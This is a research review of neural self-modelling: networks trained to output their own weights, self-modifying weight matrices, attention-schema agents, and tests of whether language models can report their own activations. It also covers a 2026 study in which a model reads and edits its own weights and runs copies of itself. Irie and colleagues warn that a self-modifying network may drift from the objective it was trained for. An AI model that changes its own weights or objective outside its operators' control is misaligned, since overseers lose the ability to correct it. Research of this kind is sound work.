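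The labels that identify the weights carry no information about where each weight sits in the network, so shuffling them before training would not make the task harder. The network can learn something close to a lookup table of its own weights. It can report that weight 7,301 is 0.05 without any information about what that weight does. Each answer takes a separate forward pass that keeps nothing from the previous one, so even finding the larger of two weights requires memory outside the network.

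### How close the network came

Write $\theta_c$ for the weight at address $c$ and $f_\theta(c)$ for the network's answer. Chang and Lipson trained the network to minimise

$$L = \sum_c \left(f_\theta(c) - \theta_c\right)^2.$$

A perfect quine has $L = 0$, which means that it outputs every one of its weights correctly. This condition gives 20,100 equations in 20,100 unknowns, so the number of equations doesn't rule out a solution. One trivial solution is a network whose weights are all zero, known as the "zero quine". It describes itself exactly and completely, but only because it outputs zero for every input.

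The targets change during training, because every change to the weights changes what the network should output. Chang and Lipson updated the targets once per epoch (one pass through all the addresses). Adamax, the best of their gradient methods, reduced the loss from 90.16 to 32.10 after 100 epochs.

They did much better with a procedure they call regeneration, which replaces every weight with the network's output for that weight. Alternating one epoch of gradient descent with one regeneration reduced the loss to 0.86 after ten rounds. The typical error per weight, $\sqrt{L/20{,}100}$, fell from 0.067 before training to 0.040 with gradient descent alone and 0.0065 with regeneration.

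This improvement may be smaller than it looks. Before training, the answers are unrelated to the weights, so the loss is roughly the sum of the squared weights plus the sum of the squared answers. The typical weight was therefore no larger than about 0.067. If regeneration shrank every weight to a tenth of its size, the loss would fall to about 0.9 or less even if the network predicted its weights no better. Chang and Lipson noticed the shrinkage and found that regeneration without gradient descent quickly leads to the zero quine. They judged the solution with a loss of 0.86 to be non-trivial because its weights looked about as large as those of a normal network. Dividing the loss by the sum of the squared weights would be a better test.

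Even on the favourable reading, the copy is rough. For weights near 0.07, rounding to bfloat16 recovers the exact weight only if the error is below about 0.00024, and the typical error was 0.0065, 27 times that. If the weights kept their original size, an error this large corresponds to at most 3.4 bits per weight. That is close to the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues found transformers can memorise, but the networks are so different that this may be a coincidence.

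### Adding a second task

Chang and Lipson also trained a version that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Half of the first 100 units received the weight's address and the other half received the image. After 30 epochs the network classified 90.41% of test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits. They conclude that self-replication takes up a significant part of the network's capacity.

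I'm not sure the six-point difference in accuracy measures the conflict between self-replication and classification. The combined loss fell at first and then rose, because the self-replication error grew while classification kept improving. The network that reached 90.41% accuracy was therefore already getting worse at outputting its own weights, and one that did both well might classify less accurately. The training method may also have contributed to the conflict. Each gradient step treated the current weights as fixed targets, ignoring that a change to help classification would also change the weights the network had to output, and this can increase the total loss.

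### Networks that copy the weights they are shown

Thomas Gabor and colleagues started a related line of work in 2019. Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, use its definitions. Their networks receive four numbers: the weight's current value $v_i$, its layer $L_i$, the unit $C_i$ that it leads into, and its place $E_i$ among that unit's inputs. Self-application means running the network $N$ on all of its own weights and replacing each with the result,

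$$w_i = N(v_i, L_i, C_i, E_i).$$

The network is an ε-fixpoint, or approximate fixed point, if $|w_i - v_i| < \varepsilon$ for every weight. Illium and colleagues report that training randomly initialised networks on their own weights usually produces non-trivial fixed points with $\varepsilon \le 10^{-7}$, far more accurate than Chang and Lipson's quine.

But the input already contains the answer. The basic version uses linear networks without biases, so the output has the form

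$$av + bL + cC + dE.$$

Unless the weights are a linear function of their positions, the only exact solution is $a = 1$ and $b = c = d = 0$, which copies the first input to the output. Like the copier in von Neumann's machine, such a network can reproduce any network's weights from its input without storing information about them. Chang and Lipson's network receives only a weight's address, so it has to store information about its weights.

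The linear form also explains why repeated self-application, without training, tends to drive all the weights to zero or infinity. Suppose a network has three layers of weights and multiplies its input value by $a$, ignoring position. One self-application multiplies every weight by $a$, so the new network multiplies its input value by $a \cdot a^3 = a^4$. A factor of 0.9 becomes 0.66, then 0.19, then nearly zero. A factor of 1.1 becomes 1.46, then 4.6, then more than 400. When $a$ is close to 1, its difference from 1 roughly quadruples each time, so an error of $10^{-7}$ passes $10^{-5}$ after four self-applications.

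Training can counter this instability. According to *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves*, a 2021 method by Randazzo and colleagues kept self-replicating networks stable over several generations by training them to act as "sinks" in the space of weights. Illium and colleagues explain that the training objective uses the offspring of a slightly perturbed network instead of the network's own weights. If training succeeds, networks near the sink produce offspring closer to it, so copying reduces errors.

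Illium and colleagues then used self-replicators as parts of a larger network, which they call an organism network. Each connection in it is a small "particle" network with a fifth input $x$. The particle has to multiply $x$ by a learned number, as an ordinary weight would, and also reproduce its own weights. When the organism network learned to add two numbers, all the particles became self-replicators, and some remained self-replicators through several self-applications even after the experimenters added noise larger than $10^{-5}$.

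When the organism learned to classify small MNIST images, its accuracy passed 80%, but only about a quarter of the particles became self-replicators, and these were less robust to noise. The self-replicators mostly connected to pixels near the edges of the image, which are usually blank, so they contributed little to the classification. Removing them hardly changed the accuracy, while removing the other particles destroyed it.

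A linear particle can do both jobs, since it can pass $v$ through unchanged and multiply $x$ by any number. Illium and colleagues had also shifted the training schedule toward classification, so the conflict probably comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. *Self-Replication Goals*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Gabor and colleagues, reports that a second task can stabilise self-replication. Copying a number from the input takes far less capacity than storing 20,100 numbers, so this result need not contradict Chang and Lipson's.

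### How much the outside program does

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, objects that neural quines depend on code they don't produce. In Chang and Lipson's experiment, an ordinary program lists the weights' addresses, collects the network's outputs, puts them into a new network and runs the training.

Schmidgall's alternative is a recurrent network that outputs, one character at a time, the program that trains it. The program reads its own source code, builds a network, and trains it until it reproduces that code exactly. The program then writes the network's output to a new file and runs that file, which repeats the process with a new network.

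In a second experiment, each program produced two offspring with small random changes to settings such as the learning rate and the number of hidden units. At most 16 programs could run at once, and new ones replaced the oldest, so programs that trained faster left more offspring. Over 500 programs, the average training time fell from 175 to 41 seconds.

The program still depends on a programming language and an operating system. It also gets the text its network learns by reading its own source code, which a true quine does not do. The network does not output its weights. Each generation starts from new random weights, so the text describes how to make a network of this kind, but not the particular network that produced it.

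The objection is stronger against quines as self-replicators than as self-models. A reference book contains information even though its reader has to look it up, and Chang and Lipson's network does store approximate values of its own weights. Its weakness as a self-model is that it never uses these values. Like the description in a program quine, they would also be out of date as soon as someone changed a weight.

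### Networks that read and change their weights during a run

Decades before these experiments, Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described a recurrent network with direct access to its current weights. Each connection has a binary address. A group of "analysing" units outputs an address, and at the next step a special input unit receives the value of the weight at that address. Other units output an address and an amount by which to change the weight there.

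To make this trainable by gradient descent, Schmidhuber used a soft form of addressing. If $a(t)$ is the pattern on the analysing units, the input unit receives

$$\text{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\!\left(\lVert a(t) - \text{adr}(w_{ij})\rVert^2\right) w_{ij}(t),$$

where $\text{adr}(w_{ij})$ is the address of weight $w_{ij}$. The function $g$ is near 1 when the pattern matches the address and near 0 otherwise, so in practice the sum picks out one weight.

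The number of units needed to address the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of weights. Fifteen units can address 20,100 weights, and 33 can address the 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B. The network reads the actual weight, so its reading would be correct even after someone changed that weight. Ordinary networks lack the wiring to do this, but engineers could add it. However, the network reads only one weight per time step, and keeping a full record would still require storage.

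Training takes much more memory because Schmidhuber's algorithm stores the derivative of every current weight with respect to every initial weight. For 20,100 weights, that is about 400 million numbers, and the count grows with the square of the number of weights. He presented the design as a thought experiment. In a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993), he also expected gradient descent to run into many local minima, where training gets stuck at a poor solution.

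Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical by replacing addresses with vectors. (Schmidhuber is one of the coauthors.) At each step, a matrix $W$ turns the input into an output, two vectors $k$ and $q$, and a learning rate $\beta$. A function $\phi$ turns $k$ and $q$ into positive numbers that add up to one, so $W\phi(k)$ and $W\phi(q)$ are weighted averages of the columns of $W$. The matrix then changes to

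$$W + \sigma(\beta)\left(W\phi(q) - W\phi(k)\right)\phi(k)^\top,$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. For example, if $\phi(k)$ selects column 5, $\phi(q)$ selects column 9 and $\sigma(\beta)$ is 0.5, column 5 moves halfway toward column 9. Gradient descent trains only the initial values of $W$, and every later change comes from $W$ itself.

Each query reads much more than a single weight, but only a small part of the matrix. In the basic design with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, $W$ has 385 rows and 49,280 entries, and a query returns 385 numbers. These numbers affect only the update, so the network cannot report them directly.

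Irie and colleagues trained a model with 968,000 parameters to play six video games and tested it on new levels. It averaged 20.0 on a normalised score, compared with 15.3 for a version that couldn't modify itself. Regularly resetting the changes removed nearly all of the benefit. But a model in which one fixed matrix modified a second matrix scored 18.6, and the scores of both models varied by nearly two points between runs and test sets. Changing weights while the model was running clearly helped, but the experiment gives little evidence that a matrix gains much from modifying itself rather than another matrix.

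The self-referential model did have a small advantage when the task changed partway through. After learning to classify handwritten characters, it classified photographs with 53.3% accuracy, against 50.4% for the model with a fixed matrix. Irie and colleagues also warn that a network that changes itself is not guaranteed to preserve the objective it was trained for.

Recent architectures have extended this approach. *Nested Learning* (2025) describes memory modules that generate their own training targets as they process a text. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the design to images, with five modules that store content, produce keys and values, and control the learning rate and forgetting. Unrestricted self-updates were unstable, so *VisionHOPE* limits the size of each update.

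*Dataflow Matrix Machines as a Model of Computations with Linear Streams* (2017) describes a network that can access all its weights at once. Its neurons can output whole matrices, and one neuron, called Self, outputs the matrix that the network uses as its weights. Other neurons can read this matrix and send changes to it. The original obstacle arises when each output carries one number, but here a single output carries as many numbers as the network has weights. This doesn't help an ordinary transformer, because the design relies on making the output as large as the weights it describes.

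### Self-description with billions of weights

Querying a large network about every weight takes much less computation than training the network. A forward pass of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 16 billion operations per token, so 8 billion one-token queries would take about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training the model on 15 trillion tokens took roughly $7 \times 10^{23}$. If each query in quine training took three times as many operations as a forward pass, 100 epochs would use about 5% of the original training computation.

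Storage is a more serious problem, because the weights hold far more bits than the network can memorise. Training could make the weights more regular and so easier to store, but the shrinkage in Chang and Lipson's experiment suggests that this might go too far and push them towards zero, since a network whose weights are all zero is the easiest to describe.

A language model can instead read its weights through software. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model can read and change its own weights, run copies of itself, and compare an edited copy with the original, but it cannot use gradients or an optimiser. An edit succeeds if it raises accuracy on problems the model did not see while editing. In some of the paper's examples, a damaged copy of the model got image questions wrong and a repaired copy got them right.

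A repair is better evidence of understanding than a correct list of weights, because the model has to find a change that improves behaviour. Individual examples do not give a success rate, however, and the model could find a repair by trial and error, since it can test each edit. Comparing it with a simple search that gets the same number of tests would show how much its reasoning contributes. Giving the same weights and tools to a different model of similar ability would show whether a model has any advantage in repairing its own weights.

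## Experiments with agents that model their own attention

An attention schema is a system's simplified model of its own attention, which the system uses to decide where to direct that attention next. It is much less detailed than the self-description produced by a network trained to output its own weights, but that network never uses its description. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued since 2011 that the human brain contains an attention schema. Several groups have built attention schemas into artificial agents to find out whether they help.

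### Graziano's two claims

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) describes attention as a competition between signals in the brain. When a person attends to an apple, the signals that represent the apple suppress competing signals and gain more influence over memory and action. A sudden or bright stimulus can win this competition automatically, but the brain can also favour a signal because it serves the current goal.

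Graziano's first claim is an engineering one, that a brain controls its attention better if it has a simple model of that attention. He compares this model to the body schema, the brain's rough model of the body's shape and position. If someone's arm is numb and hidden from view, the body schema can no longer track it, and the person has trouble even holding the arm still. The body schema can also expand. Graziano and Webb mention women in feathered hats who learned to get into cars without hitting the feathers.

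His second claim, about consciousness, is that people say they are aware of the apple because their brains form a simplified description of attending to it, and "awareness" is what that description depicts.

Even if every good controller of attention needs a model of it, that would not show that the model has anything to do with experience. People who think controllers need such a model often cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, but the theorem doesn't require a controller to contain an internal model, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

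### Why a useful schema gives a wrong description

To control its attention, a brain needs to know where that attention is, how strong it is and what will happen if it moves. Information about neurons or competing signals would not improve control, so a schema that omits it is a good summary for this purpose, just as an optimal code uses no bits for facts that don't affect any decision.

If the brain systems that produce speech get information about attention only from the schema, a person asked what it is like to see an apple could report only what the schema contains: something inside them that takes hold of the apple, makes it vivid and lets them act on it. The report would mention no physical mechanism, and the person would be confident in it because those systems would have no other information about attention to contradict it.

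Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, compare the belief in a nonphysical inner experience to a phantom limb. Some people who have lost an arm still feel it because their body schema still includes it. Wilterson and Graziano think the belief similarly comes from a simplified model. They prefer to call awareness a caricature rather than an illusion, because a caricature depicts something real, in this case attention.

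This explanation has a gap, because leaving out a mechanism is different from denying that there is one. A street map leaves out the water pipes, but its readers don't conclude that the town has none. A person whose schema contained nothing about mechanism might say, "I don't know how it works."

Graziano and Webb's comparison with colour suggests an answer. Light reflected from an apple has a complicated spectrum, which the visual system reduces to a single property, red. The apple looks simply red, not like a mixture with parts missing. If the schema similarly depicts many competing signals as one simple thing, it misrepresents them as well as leaving out detail. This is a plausible hypothesis about what the human schema contains, but experiments on artificial agents haven't tested it.

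A network's self-model can be good for control and still be inaccurate about how the network works, and any report that relies on it will have the same errors. This is true whether or not the network has experiences.

### An agent that tracks a ball

Wilterson and Graziano tested the engineering claim with a simple video game. A ball falls through a 10 × 10 pixel grid, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle at the bottom. The ball moves diagonally and then turns straight down at a point that varies from game to game. Visual noise turns each pixel black half the time, which makes the ball very hard to see. The agent has a "spotlight", a noise-free square of 3 × 3 pixels. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent can move it one pixel in any direction at every step.

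The attention schema was a second 10 × 10 grid, in which a black square showed the spotlight's current position. The grid contained no information about the ball. The agent was a network with three layers of 200 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning over 150,000 games. It could also use a record of everything it had seen in the current game.

At each of the ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. With the schema, agents reached a tracking score of about 3.5 out of 5, meaning the spotlight covered the ball on about 8.5 of the ten steps. They caught about 70% of the balls. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the schema after training, performance fell sharply. Agents trained without the schema reached a tracking score of about 0.4, or about 5.4 steps out of ten. These results are averages over five agents with different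 random starting weights.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the main grid already shows where the spotlight is, because the spotlight is the one clean patch in a noisy picture. This is their reply to the objection that the agents without a schema failed because they lacked information they needed.

That reply is too strong for any single frame. A 3 × 3 patch of pure noise has at most one black pixel about 2% of the time, and then looks just like the spotlight. The spotlight has 64 possible positions, and some of them overlap the real one and share its clean pixels, so each frame contains more than one false match on average. An agent could rule these out by comparing several frames, since it remembers the whole game, but this is much harder than reading the position from a separate grid. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger or longer-trained network might have managed without the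 schema.

The way the spotlight moves also matters, because the agent can shift it only one pixel at a time and has to know its current position to choose the right move. If the agent could send the spotlight directly to any column, it would mainly need to know where the ball was. The experiment shows that a schema helps a small network control attention that moves step by step and is hard to locate, but not that every form of attention needs one.

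### Whether an agent can learn its own schema

In the 2021 experiment, the designers built the schema and kept it accurate, so the agent never had to create a self-model. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues removed that help in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024). Their agent played a similar game and also had a second grid with a black square. The square started at the spotlight's position but no longer followed it automatically. Instead, the agent chose how to move the square, and it got no reward for matching the square to the spotlight.

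Half of the pixels were again noisy. The agent could score up to 4 for tracking and 2 for catching.

| Condition | Tracking score | Catching score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained agent, square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

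The agent that controlled the square did as well as one with a perfect built-in schema, although its square did not copy the spotlight exactly. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the spotlight's position from different inputs. The network was right 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone, 61% from the square alone, and 81% from both. When the square moved at random, the network was right 40% of the time from the square alone. The agent had learned a partial self-model, which gave it information about the spotlight that the picture did not.

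The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious and the agent hardly needed the square. When there was no noise, the agent could see the ball anywhere. This fits the theory of lossy summaries, since a self-model is worth the resources it uses only if it supplies information that the system can't easily get elsewhere.

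Piefke and colleagues partly answer the objection that the designers built the schema in. But they still gave the agent a square of the right size in the right starting position, and allowed the square only three moves, all downwards. They plan to repeat the experiment with an unstructured resource. They had also removed the earlier agent's memory of the game, so the square was the new agent's only record of the past. The square may have helped partly by recording the ball's direction as well as the spotlight's position. Testing an agent with both a memory and a free square would show how much of the benefit comes from modelling attention.

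### Attention in people and in transformers

In a transformer, "attention" instead means the weighting of earlier tokens by attention heads. A head's weights are positive and add up to one, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. This trade-off resembles the competition that Graziano and Webb describe. In both cases, the selected information also has more influence on what the system does next.

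Transformer attention resembles human attention less closely in how it is controlled. A person usually has one main focus, which lasts for a while and takes effort to maintain. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which calculates new weights for every token, so a head's focus can jump from one end of a text to the other in one step. A head doesn't need a record of its previous focus, so the main reason the ball-tracking agent needed a schema is absent. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, also warns that the relationship between biological attention and its use in artificial networks is often unclear.

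Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, accept that the mechanisms differ but argue that the principle still applies, because whatever selects information strongly affects behaviour. A model of that selection should therefore help predict behaviour, including that of others. This argument fits cooperation better than it fits controlling a single spotlight.

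### Teams of agents

*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five agent designs that used transformer-style attention. One had no recurrent network. In three others, a recurrent network came before, after or alongside attention. In the fifth, which represented the attention schema, the recurrent network learned to predict the output of attention and could also switch off individual attention scores.

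The agents played two cooperative games. In GhostRun, each agent sees only part of the world, and the team loses points for every ghost that any member can see. In MazeCleaners, two agents clean a 13 × 13 maze as fast as possible. The schema design did best in GhostRun across ten random starts, in both the training environment and a changed one. A version of it also did best in MazeCleaners. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal".

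They also changed parts of the schema design to find out which mattered. In GhostRun, the best results came from the original version and a version that acted on the predicted output of attention instead of the actual output. Versions with no switches did worse, as did versions in which the switches controlled the agent's actions or the output of attention. This suggests that the benefit came partly from controlling attention directly, not just from having a recurrent network.

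Neither game shows that the schema improved cooperation itself. An agent that notices ghosts better will avoid more of them, which raises the team's score even if the agent does not represent what its teammates are doing. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the recurrent network can represent and predict the attention of others.

### Judging another network's attention

Farrell and colleagues tested this more directly with an image-based version of the same design. They first trained networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Networks with a schema also had to predict their own attention, and this task counted for 5% of the training objective. Each network then acted as a "sender": it classified new pictures while they recorded its attention scores. They kept one copy of each record intact and scrambled another.

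A second network, the "receiver", had to tell the real records from the scrambled ones. It had also learned to classify pictures, and Farrell and colleagues trained only its final part on the new task. In an earlier experiment, people could tell a real person's gaze shifts from the same shifts in random order. The table gives the receiver's percentage of correct judgements, averaged over 27 measurements in each case. Guessing would give 50%.

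| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the receiver a schema added 10 points when the sender had one too, but only 2 points when it didn't. Giving the sender a schema added 18 to 26 points. An attention schema therefore helped a network read other networks' attention, but it mainly made the network's own attention easier for others to read.

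Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict itself becomes more regular, and so easier for others to predict. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* supports this with its finding that networks became simpler when they learned to predict their own internal states. But Farrell and colleagues' schema networks also had switches that set some attention scores to zero, and the experiment used the scores after this step. Scrambling a record would scatter these zeros, which might make the scrambled record easy to spot even if the network had not learned to predict itself. Training a network with the switches but without the prediction task would separate the two explanations.

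Farrell and colleagues checked whether the schema helped only because it made the networks more complex. They retrained the networks on a different pair of picture categories and found no significant difference between those with and without a schema. The schema did not significantly improve the original picture task either. This is weak evidence that complexity made no difference, because the retraining test had a statistical power of only 0.11, meaning it would detect a real difference of the size they observed about one time in nine. The check also doesn't rule out that some other module of similar complexity would have helped networks judge attention.

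In their last experiment, two networks coloured in a picture together. On each turn, each chose pixels to paint without seeing the other's current choice. They shared a reward that went up with each newly painted pixel and down when their choices overlapped. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04 and overlapped by an average of 54.5 pixels. Mixed pairs earned 1.91 and overlapped by 54.9 pixels, and pairs without a schema earned 1.76 and overlapped by 57.8 pixels.

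In the mixed pairs, the network with a schema painted few pixels, while its partner painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made the first network easier to predict. A simpler possibility is that a partner that paints very little is easy to avoid even without predicting its choices. The higher rewards show that the schema design helped with this task, but not whether better prediction was the reason.

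### A compressed model of attention inside a transformer

In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) put a schema inside the attention mechanism. Their module takes the scores that a transformer turns into attention weights and matches them to the nearest entries in a learned list of codes. It then reconstructs the scores from those codes and adds the result to the original scores. The codes are a lossy model of the network's own attention, and they directly affect what the network attends to.

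Vision transformers with this module learned faster than ordinary ones and classified images more accurately on most of the datasets. Farrell and colleagues' schema, by contrast, gave no significant benefit on ordinary image classification. Saxena and colleagues also trained networks to do two tasks with the same pictures of three clusters of dots. Depending on a number it was given, the network judged either whether the clusters formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of the dots were in the upper half. Accuracy was 78.7% without the module and 96.7% with it. In other combined tasks, the gains were often below one percentage point. For one type of deliberately misleading image, the module worsened results on one dataset and had mixed effects on two others.

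These gains may have little to do with self-modelling. If the module reconstructs the attention scores well, adding its output to the original scores nearly doubles them, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring items. The module's extra weights, which the ordinary transformer lacked, could also explain the gains. Comparisons with a transformer that simply doubled its scores, and with one that had a different module of the same size, would test these explanations.

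Saxena and colleagues also added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7% to 62.4%, but most gains on other language tasks were below one point. Their description suggests that the comparison was uneven, because the ordinary model's last layer started with random weights, while the last layer of the model with the module seems to have kept its pretrained weights.

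### Whether language models have an attention schema

In all these experiments, researchers added a module designed for the purpose, or at least a place to keep a schema. Apparently nobody has yet found a language model that developed an attention schema by itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of ways to assess consciousness in AI, says that language models arguably already have an attention mechanism, but on Graziano's theory they would also need a descriptive model of it.

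A transformer doesn't automatically get a model of its own attention, because a head passes on the information it has read but not the attention weights it used. A later layer would have to use the earlier heads' output to infer where they were attending, much as the ball-tracking agent had to infer the spotlight's position from a clean patch of pixels.

A language model might learn a schema of its own attention where that helps, for example to detect that it is relying on the wrong document. To show that a model had such a schema, researchers would first need to find activity that tracked its attention and not just the content of the documents. They would then have to change that activity and see whether the model's later attention changed as the schema predicts.

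A chatbot's statements about its own awareness can't settle the question either, because human writing is full of descriptions of awareness and a model can reproduce them without an attention schema.

### What follows for consciousness

Wilterson and Graziano answer both yes and no to whether their ball-tracking agent is conscious. If someone could put the agent's information about its attention into words, they suggest, it would describe a third thing, separate from the ball and the paddle, that moves, can be directed, and makes success possible when it covers the ball. This is a simple version of the information that they think leads people to believe they are aware. But the agent can't report any of this, so Wilterson and Graziano wrote the description for it.

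Critics who think consciousness is more than information will object that this explains why people claim to have experiences, not why they have them. Graziano replies that everything people believe about themselves, including their certainty that they have experiences, has to come from information in their brains. He thinks that once we explain that information, there is no further feeling to explain. The ball-tracking experiments don't help decide between these positions, since both are compatible with a schema that improves control.

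*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) compares the attention schema theory with two rival theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory emphasises the sharing of information between parts of the brain, while information generation theory emphasises the brain's ability to generate coherent experiences internally. Graziano and Webb consider shared information necessary but not sufficient. Sharing information about an apple lets a person report that it is red, but on their view the brain must construct separate information about awareness before the person can report being aware of the apple. A workspace theorist could accept that people have an attention schema and treat it as part of the information that the workspace shares. Juliani and colleagues set aside integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends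 on how a system is organised, regardless of what it can do. On that theory, better scores in a game would not be evidence of consciousness.

Human experiments provide a more direct test, because Graziano's theory predicts that people will have trouble controlling their attention to things they are not aware of. Thorat, who was also one of Piefke's coauthors, and Chopra reviewed this evidence in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026). In the 2006 study they emphasise most, people had to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. They did worst when only 5% of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for them to tell which direction. When 20% did, people could see the motion clearly, and the dots had no detectable effect. People seem to have been better at ignoring the motion when they could see it.

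Thorat and Chopra conclude that awareness is associated with control over attention, but they don't think this establishes the theory. A stronger signal could produce both awareness and better control without either causing the other. In several of the other studies, people probably also had more information about the things they were aware of, which could explain their better control. Thorat and Chopra add that a full theory would have to explain much more than attention, including why pain hurts and why red looks more like orange than like blue.

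## Measurements of what language models can report about their own activations

Researchers have measured what ordinary language models can report about their own activations in two main ways. In one, they label sentences by the activations the sentences produce, then ask the model to label new ones. In the other, they change the activations and ask the model whether anything has changed. Models often do badly on both tests. Too little room in the residual stream would explain this, but so would a lack of training or the lack of a path from the activation to the answer.

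### Labelling sentences by their activations

In neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, a person sees a score that a computer calculates from their brain activity and learns to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, adapted the technique for language models. Their reporting task has four steps:

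1. The model reads a sentence in which someone describes a moral or immoral action.
2. The researchers average the residual vectors of the sentence's tokens at one layer, which gives a single vector $\bar{h}$.
3. They choose a direction $w$ and calculate the activation along it, $a = w^\top \bar{h}$. The sentence gets the label 1 if $a$ is above the median and 0 otherwise.
4. They show the model a series of labelled sentences followed by a new one, and record whether it gives "0" or "1" the higher probability as the next label.

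The prompt describes the label as a score of the model's "brain" activation. It doesn't specify which direction the researchers chose, so the model has to infer the direction from the examples.

One direction had a clear meaning because it best separated acceptable from unacceptable actions. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most have no obvious meaning.

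Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately when given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on principal components with high variance than on those with low variance. But it did much worse than an "ideal observer", a linear classifier that can read all the activations. Ji-An and colleagues infer that the directions a model can report span a space with far fewer dimensions than its activation space. They don't say how many dimensions the reportable space has.

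### Labels that the text gives away

When a model's weights are fixed, the sentence it reads determines its activations, so any label for the activations is also a label for the sentence. The model could label sentences along the moral direction just by judging the actions they describe. Classifying a film review as positive also uses a model's activations, but it isn't generally considered introspection.

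In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether such shortcuts could explain the results. For the principal components, they trained a linear classifier on the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. This classifier predicted the labels for the first component at least as well as the model did, and the results were similar for the other components.

The researchers randomly shuffled the moral labels and fitted a new direction to them. A model with access to its activations could in principle report this direction too, but it can no longer rely on the direction's moral meaning. Accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common label. The same happened with Llama 3.1 70B and with a Qwen model that could read more examples than its residual stream has dimensions, so a shortage of examples does not explain the drop.

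The results of a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also do not establish that a model can examine its own activations. In the test, the model predicts how strongly its activations favour a true answer, such as Paris as the capital of France, when the prompt suggests a false one, such as Rome. The strengths fall into three groups, and Llama 3 70B chose the right group 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the embeddings of two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", and it chose the right group 50% of the time.

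The shuffled-label test is less decisive than it looks, because shuffling removes more than meaning. Unless the fitting procedure penalises large weights, a classifier fitted to random labels gives an activation score that depends about as much on components with tiny variance as on those with high variance. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models report low-variance directions badly, so low variance may account for part of the drop. Singh and colleagues claim that success on the original task does not require privileged access, but they do not claim that every version of the task must have this flaw.

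### What remains of the claim about dimension

The original experiment's ranking of directions is still valid, with Llama 3.1 8B labelling sentences better along directions that had a clear meaning or high variance. A lossy self-model that minimised squared error would also keep high-variance directions first, but a system that read only the words could produce the same ranking.

The model does worse than the ideal observer, which shows that the activations contain information that the model's answers don't use. But the observer is designed for this problem, while the model has to work out from examples what the labels mean. The model may have access to an activation and still be bad at learning which activation the researchers want it to report.

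The method also limited the dimension it could find. Ji-An and colleagues calculated the principal components from the averages of 600 sentences, which can vary along at most 599 independent directions. Even perfect reports on every component would therefore have covered only 15% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

It is therefore plausible that models can report only some of their activations, but the experiment doesn't measure how many of them. A better test needs an activation that the text doesn't determine, which researchers can create by changing the activations directly.

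### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic made a vector for each of 50 words. He recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to a request to talk about the word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting vector $v$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered a different question:

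$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The text was the same whether or not he injected anything, so the model could not find the answer in the prompt.

When a concept was injected into their activations at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Neither model reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so a false-alarm rate above about 3% is unlikely.

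Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that injection makes a model answer yes to any question, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The second was that the model claims a detection because the prompt gives it no other opening to talk about the concept, so he changed the prompt to let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still reported injections at nearly the same rate, on 18% of 50 trials.

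Some of the failures show the difference between being in a state and representing it. In one trial, a model injected with the vector for "ocean" denied detecting any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. The vector changed what the model wrote without leading it to report a change.

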